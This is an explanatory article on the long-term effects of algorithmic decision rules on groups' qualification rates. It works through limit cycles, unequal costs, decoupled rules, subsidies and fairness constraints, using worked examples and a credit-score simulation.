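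That group's rate rises to 80% in the next round and the other group's falls to 40%. The institution then switches to the other group's line and the rates swap again, producing the limit cycle of Proposition 4.4. (The proof gives the lower rate as G(w(1 − a)), which would be 60% here, but the paper's own formula for TPR − FPR gives G(w(1 − 2a)), or 40%.) Over two rounds each group averages 60%, the same as at the balanced equilibrium. But the rule in any one round suits only one of the groups, and which one depends on when people apply.

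When gains and losses are equal, the institution loses 10 by misjudging 1% of either group, whatever the group's qualification rate. The two groups' lines and every line between them are then equally good for the institution, so the outcome depends on how it breaks ties.

Retraining can also cause cycles when people game a rule instead of becoming qualified. In one setting in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), some people change their features to meet a cutoff and others don't respond to it. At any cutoff that might otherwise be stable, the decision maker can do better by lowering it slightly, because this improves its decisions about the people who don't respond. So no cutoff is stable, and repeated retraining makes the rule oscillate between two values.

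### A balanced outcome can be stable

The paper's propositions cover two families of distributions, and in both the institution's best rule jumps from one group's ideal to the other's. They don't establish the more general claim, which Liu and colleagues make in their discussion of related work, that differences in features between groups necessarily lead to disparate equilibria. Nor do they establish the similar claim in Liu's Microsoft Research summary, *When bias begets bias*, that when no single rule is best for every group, all stable outcomes leave some group with a lower qualification rate than another.

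A compromise can be stable if scores are distributed differently. Suppose the dividing lines are still 0.4 and 0.8, but the 0.4 group's qualified members all score between them, with none at 0.4 and steadily more towards 0.8. The 0.8 group's unqualified members score in the same range, with steadily fewer towards 0.8 and none at 0.8. Each group still has an error-free cutoff. Suppose also that the groups are equal in size, gains equal losses, costs are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and the reward is two-thirds.

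A cutoff of 0.6 now rejects a quarter of the 0.4 group's qualified members and accepts a quarter of the 0.8 group's unqualified ones. TPR − FPR is 0.75 in both groups, so half of each group invests. At those rates, the institution has no reason to move the cutoff, because lowering it slightly would add more unqualified people than qualified ones, and raising it slightly would exclude more qualified people than unqualified ones.

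If a disturbance moves both groups' qualification rates to 55%, the institution lowers the cutoff to 0.58 and the rates become about 53% and 47%. One round later they are 49.9% and 50.1%. Both rates converge to 50% whenever each group starts with some qualified and some unqualified people. A joint rule for different groups therefore doesn't always produce unequal qualification rates.

If no joint rule is errorless for every group, TPR − FPR is below 1 in at least one group. That group's qualification rate stays below the level it would reach under an errorless rule, as long as some members have investment costs low enough to invest under that rule but too high to invest under the joint one. In the balanced example, both groups reach 50%, although errorless rules would bring them to 67%.

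Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, also let groups differ in their features, but in their model a person's future qualification depends on both their current qualification and the decision they receive. They prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the institution's cutoffs change continuously with the qualification rates, though the rates may oscillate instead of converging to it.

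### When one group has higher costs

So far both groups have had the same costs of becoming qualified. If one group's costs are higher, its qualification rate can be lower even if the institution's error rates are the same for both groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) uses the same response formula as Liu et al. and shows that equal error rates and equal rewards don't close this gap when one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution.

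In one of Penn and Patty's examples, two groups have normally distributed costs of complying, with means of 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A person with a negative cost would comply without any reward. If complying raises the expected reward by 1 in both groups, 84% of the low-cost group and 50% of the high-cost group comply. If the two cost distributions cross, however, Penn and Patty show that some common reward can equalise the compliance rates, although it may have to discourage compliance.

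A joint rule can make the disadvantage worse. An example uses the earlier Gaussian model, with lines 45 degrees apart, a reward of 0.8 and an institution whose gains exceed its losses. Group 2's costs are still uniform from 0 to 1, but group 1's are now uniform from 0 to 2.5. Errorless rules would give qualification rates of 32% in group 1 and 80% in group 2.

Suppose the institution starts with group 1's line. Group 1's qualification rate reaches its ceiling of 32%, but group 2's reaches 40% even though the rule misclassifies a quarter of its members. Since group 2 has more qualified people, the institution switches to group 2's line. Group 2's rate then rises to 80% and group 1's falls to 16%. The joint rule makes group 2's rate five times group 1's, whereas differences in cost alone would make it two and a half times as high.

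Proposition 4.5 states the general condition for this result. If G₁ and G₂ are the groups' cost distributions and a is the angle between their lines as a fraction of 180 degrees, the only equilibrium with investment is at group 2's line whenever

G₁(w) < G₂(w(1 − 2a)).

The condition is that even group 1's best rate is lower than group 2's rate under group 1's rule. In the example, this happens when group 1's maximum cost exceeds 2. If the maximum is 1.5, the process can settle at group 1's line, with rates of 53% for group 1 and 40% for group 2, or at group 2's line, with rates of 27% and 80%. A subsidy that lowers group 1's costs far enough can therefore restore an equilibrium that favors group 1.

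A common standard has a similar effect when people compete for a fixed share of places. Celis and colleagues find that the disadvantaged group puts in more effort when each group has its own share of the places, because it then faces a lower bar.

The proof of Proposition 4.5 assumes, without stating it, that the institution's gains exceed its losses, and the result reverses if they don't. An institution that loses more from accepting an unqualified person than it gains from accepting a qualified one fits its rule to the less qualified group, which in the example is always group 1. The process then settles at group 1's line, with 32% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 qualified. Group 1 gets the rule that suits it because its costs are higher, and the institution misjudges group 2. This would happen with a lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan.

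## Separate rules and subsidies as remedies

Decoupling would let the university in the SAT example use a cutoff of 1200 for one group and 1500 for the other. Each cutoff perfectly separates qualified from unqualified applicants in its group, so the share who are qualified would reach its maximum of 80% in both groups. Under a joint rule, that share stays at 20% in the 1200 group. The university would also gain, admitting 1,600 qualified students instead of 850 and still no unqualified ones.

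Liu and colleagues generalise this in Proposition 4.6. If each group has a rule that makes no errors for that group, separate rules bring every group to G(w), and no equilibrium under a joint rule gives any group a higher rate. If no joint rule is free of errors for every group, at least one group does strictly better under separate rules. Separate rules also stop the cycling in the Gaussian model, because the institution no longer has to choose between the groups' lines.

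Separate rules don't remove a gap that comes from costs. In the earlier example with unequal costs, they still leave group 1 at 32% and group 2 at 80%.

### When separate rules leave a group behind

When the rules make errors, decoupling can do harm. In the pass/unclear/fail test, a group settles at 60% qualified under the lenient rule and 30% under the strict one. The institution uses the lenient rule only if more than 37.5% of the people it judges are qualified.

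Suppose two groups of equal size take the test, with 60% qualified in one and 35% in the other. Under a joint rule, the institution looks at the average, 47.5%, and is lenient with everyone. Both groups then settle at 60%. Under separate rules, the institution is strict with the 35% group, which falls to 30% and stays there.

Decoupling increases the institution's profit from the 35% group only in the first round. In that round, the institution earns 175 for every 1,000 members of the group under the strict rule and 155 under the lenient one. From the next round on, it earns 150 under the strict rule instead of 480 under the lenient one, so an institution that anticipated the group's response would not choose the strict rule. If the institution kept the joint rule for just one round before decoupling, both groups would be at 60%, and separate rules would keep them there.

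The joint rule can also hurt the group with the higher rate. Suppose the 60% group is only a fifth of the population and everyone else is at 30%. The average is 36%, so the institution is strict with everyone and the 60% group falls to 30%. Separate rules would protect that group without hurting the other. With these starting rates, the joint rule raises the lower group's rate only if the 60% group makes up more than a quarter of the population.

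Separate rules can lower qualification rates even when no group is trapped, because the most profitable rule isn't necessarily the one that gives people the strongest reason to invest. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. Among qualified people, scores become steadily more common towards 1, with density 2x at score x. Among unqualified people they become steadily rarer, with density 2(1 − x). If gains equal losses, the institution's best cutoff is 1 − π, which gives

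TPR − FPR = 2π(1 − π).

The incentive to become qualified is strongest at a cutoff of 0.5, which the institution chooses only when half of the people are qualified. Suppose two groups are of equal size, the reward is 1, and costs are uniformly distributed from 0 to 0.8 in one group and from 0 to 1.25 in the other. Separate rules lead to qualification rates of 60% and 37.5%, both slightly lower than the rates of about 62.5% and 40% under a joint rule. The joint rule produces higher rates because the average rate is close to 50%, which puts the cutoff close to 0.5.

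Decoupling also requires the institution to know each person's group and act on it, which US law largely forbids when the groups are racial. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race and other traits in any aspect of a credit transaction, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. Since 21 July 2026, a federal rule has barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. Two organisations represented by the National Consumer Law Center sued over the rule in October, as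 Rouzer (2026) reports in the Center's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

### Subsidies and overshooting

A subsidy changes people's costs and leaves the institution free to choose its rule. If some rule has almost no errors, a large enough subsidy reliably works. In the earlier example of a rule with 1% errors, Corollary 3.3 of Liu and colleagues implies that cutting everyone's cost by a tenth is enough to guarantee a qualification rate of at least 80%, the highest rate possible before the subsidy.

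Proposition 5.2 covers the case where errors are unavoidable. It states that if a group is at an equilibrium and a subsidy raises G at every cost level, a new equilibrium exists with a higher qualification rate. At the old rate, the institution's rule gives people the same incentive as before, but more of them now find it worth investing. As in Proposition 5.1, nobody would invest if everyone were qualified. Somewhere between those two rates, the share of people who invest must equal the share who are already qualified. (This step requires TPR − FPR to change continuously with the qualification rate, which the proposition doesn't state.)

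Sometimes a small, temporary subsidy is enough. In the pass/unclear/fail test, a group stuck at 30% needs to get above 37.5%. If a subsidy raises the share of people with costs below 0.5 from 30% to 38%, the institution becomes lenient after one round, and the group stays at 60% even if the subsidy then ends. However, Dianat and colleagues' experiment with temporary payments to firms suggests that people may not respond so predictably.

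Proposition 5.2 doesn't guarantee that the group will reach the higher equilibrium. If the group starts from its old equilibrium, its rate rises each round while it is below the next equilibrium up, so the group can miss that equilibrium only by jumping past it.

In the example with steadily changing scores, a group's qualification rate settles at 50% when the reward is 1 and costs range from 0 to 1. If a subsidy reduces the maximum cost to 0.8, the equilibrium rises to 60%. The rate moves from 50% to 62.5%, then 58.6%, then 60.7%, with the swings shrinking until it settles.

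If the subsidy instead reduces the maximum cost to 0.6, the new equilibrium is 70%, but the qualification rate jumps to 83% in the next round. With so few unqualified people left, the institution lowers its cutoff to 0.17 and accepts 69% of them. Being qualified then makes little difference to a person's chances of being accepted, so only 46% of the next batch invest. The rate eventually alternates between about 83% and 47%, averaging 65%. A smaller subsidy that reduced the maximum cost to 0.7 could have achieved the same average without cycling.

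### Subsidising one of two groups

Under a joint rule, a subsidy for one group can affect the other. In the unequal-cost example, an institution whose gains exceed its losses settles at group 2's line. Suppose a subsidy reduces group 1's maximum cost from 2.5 to 1.6. The table compares the possible outcomes with those of separate rules.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint rule, no subsidy | 16% | 80% |
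| Joint rule at group 2's line, subsidy | 25% | 80% |
| Joint rule at group 1's line, subsidy | 50% | 40% |
| Separate rules, no subsidy | 32% | 80% |
| Separate rules, subsidy | 50% | 80% |

Starting from the old state, the qualified share of group 1 rises to 25% and group 2 loses nothing, because group 2 still has more qualified people and the institution keeps using group 2's line. But the subsidy also creates a stable equilibrium at group 1's line, where only 40% of group 2 is qualified. The process reaches this equilibrium if group 1 ever has more qualified people than group 2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possible cost to the advantaged group, but suggest that the subsidised equilibria might still be considered more equitable. The gap between the groups at group 1's line is only 10 percentage points, although fewer people are qualified overall than at group 2's line.

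In this example, decoupling alone helps group 1 more than the subsidy alone does when it starts from the old state. Both groups do best when decoupling and the subsidy are combined.

The subsidy has a different effect if the institution loses more from an unqualified person than it gains from a qualified one. Without the subsidy, the institution stays at the line of the less qualified group 1, and the qualification rates are 32% for group 1 and 40% for group 2. With the subsidy, group 1 reaches 50% at its own line and is no longer the less qualified group, so the institution switches to group 2's line, then back again. Group 1 alternates between 50% and 25%, and group 2 between 40% and 80%. Both groups' average rates are higher than without the subsidy, but in every other round group 1's rate falls to 25%, below the 32% it had before.

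### A simulation with credit scores

Liu and colleagues also simulate both remedies using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve published in aggregate form in 2007. The data record scores by race and whether people later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. For each racial group, they fit one smooth curve to the scores of people who repaid and another to the scores of people who defaulted. The two curves overlap heavily, so no rule is close to error-free, even for a single group.

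The rest of the simulation is hypothetical. An applicant incurs a cost to gain the means to repay, for example by taking job preparation classes, and then draws a score from the matching curve for their group. The bank refits its cutoff each round. The researchers chose the cost distributions because the data contain nothing about costs or how borrowers respond to a lending rule.

With uniform costs and a reward of 1, decoupling raised the qualification rates of the White and Asian groups and lowered those of the Black and Hispanic groups, all by less than three percentage points. Each group had only one equilibrium under separate rules, so traps can't explain the losses. More likely, the bank's most profitable cutoffs for the Black and Hispanic groups gave their members a weaker incentive than the joint cutoff did.

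Decoupling had much larger effects when the researchers used cost distributions with two peaks, which they chose to produce several stable equilibria. Peaks at 0.57 and 0.74 created multiple equilibria for the Hispanic group, and peaks at 0.57 and 0.63 did so for the Asian group. If the starting qualification rate was too low or too high, one of the two groups ended up far below the rate it would have reached under a joint rule. A high starting rate can hurt because a bank that sees few unqualified applicants accepts almost everyone. These results show that decoupling can seriously backfire with realistic score distributions, but not that it would in practice, because the two-peaked costs are invented.

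To test subsidies, Liu and colleagues varied the Black group's mean cost while keeping the other groups' at 0.6. Lower costs generally raised the Black group's qualification rate under both joint and separate rules, though large subsidies reduced other groups' rates. Once the mean cost fell below 0.35, the Black group's own final rate began to decline. At a mean cost of 0.30, the process under separate rules entered a limit cycle, the same kind of overshooting as in the example above, and the reported rate was an average over that cycle.

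The researchers warn that their assumptions may not be realistic for this dataset and that the simulations are not policy recommendations. They note that testing the dynamics in a real application would require randomised controlled trials.

### Constraining the rule

Regulators could instead require the institution to equalise some statistic across groups. Zhang and colleagues study two such constraints, equal acceptance rates and equal true positive rates, in settings with a single equilibrium. When the groups have the same features but one finds it harder to become or stay qualified, the result depends on how acceptance affects people. If it helps them become or stay qualified, for example by giving them resources, either constraint narrows the gap between the groups or leaves it unchanged. If it mainly makes them complacent, either constraint widens the gap or leaves it unchanged.

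Zhang and colleagues prove that if two groups with different features would have reached equal rates without intervention, imposing either constraint makes those rates unequal. In their own simulation with the same credit-score data, equal acceptance rates generally brought Black and White repayment rates closer together than equal true positive rates did, and equal true positive rates sometimes widened the gap. That simulation also relies on assumed responses, so it doesn't show which constraint would work better in practice.

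In the pass/unclear/fail test, requiring equal true positive rates would force an institution with separate rules to treat both groups alike, because their features are the same. That would help the 35% group in the first example but hurt the 60% group in the second.

### Making the groups' rates equal

Other researchers have asked whether an institution can use people's responses to its decision rule to satisfy several fairness criteria at once. Two common criteria are equal error rates across groups and equal reliability of decisions, meaning that accepted people are equally likely to be qualified in every group. Unless the rule is error-free, these criteria generally conflict when the groups have different qualification rates. Making those rates equal would remove the conflict.

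Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, examine when an employer can equalise both error rates and productivity across groups. An employer that relies on a single test score can't, because it can adjust only the cutoff for each group. In their model, equal error rates require the same cutoff for both groups, but the same cutoff can't equalise productivity when one group has higher costs or starts with less skill.

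An employer that assesses many skills can adjust the weights on skills that workers can improve to steer their investment, and adjust the weights on skills they can't improve to correct the error rates. Somerstep and colleagues prove that many suitable policies exist if there are enough skills of both kinds. Their proof assumes normally distributed skills, quadratic costs and only one source of disadvantage at a time, and the employer has to know how workers will respond. Equal treatment here means equal error and acceptance rates. The employer has to weight the same skills differently for different groups to achieve it, so this solution faces the same legal obstacle as decoupling.

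Penn and Patty change the reward instead. Their institution first adds randomness to its decisions so that both groups have the same true and false positive rates, then sets a different reward for each group so that the same share of each complies. In their example with normally distributed costs, 50% of the low-cost group and 16% of the high-cost group would comply without any reward. Both groups reach 50% if the low-cost group gets no reward and the high-cost group gets enough to raise its expected gain from complying to 1. The institution could also reward both groups, and expected gains of 1 for the low-cost group and 2 for the high-cost group would bring both to 84%.

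The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for people in different groups, and this is unavoidable when one group's costs are higher throughout. Penn and Patty compare these differing consequences to means-tested benefits and income-scaled penalties, and argue that institutions can adjust rewards more easily than they can change people's private costs.

If investment costs are uniformly distributed, doubling the reward has the same effect on investment as halving the costs, as long as some people still don't invest. But a higher reward also benefits unqualified people whom the institution accepts by mistake, while a cost subsidy goes to people who invest.

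### Knowing the group without treating it differently

Institutions can also use group information without applying different standards. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) models an evaluator who has fixed, mistaken beliefs about people's ability and decides how closely to assess their work. Closer assessment gives people more reason to make an effort.

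If the evaluator can't see which group people belong to and overestimates ability on average, results fall short of what the evaluator expected. The evaluator wrongly concludes that effort achieves little and assesses less closely. People then work less, which seems to confirm the conclusion. There may be several equilibria, and in some of them beliefs are badly distorted even when the original mistake about ability is small.

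The evaluator does better by recording groups while assessing everyone equally closely. Suppose the evaluator overestimates one group's ability and underestimates the other's. The underestimated group does better than expected, so the evaluator credits its success to effort and keeps assessing closely. Because everyone is assessed equally, the close assessment also protects the overestimated group from the downward spiral. Echenique and Li prove that if the mistakes about ability are small, this policy has only one equilibrium, and the distortions are small too.
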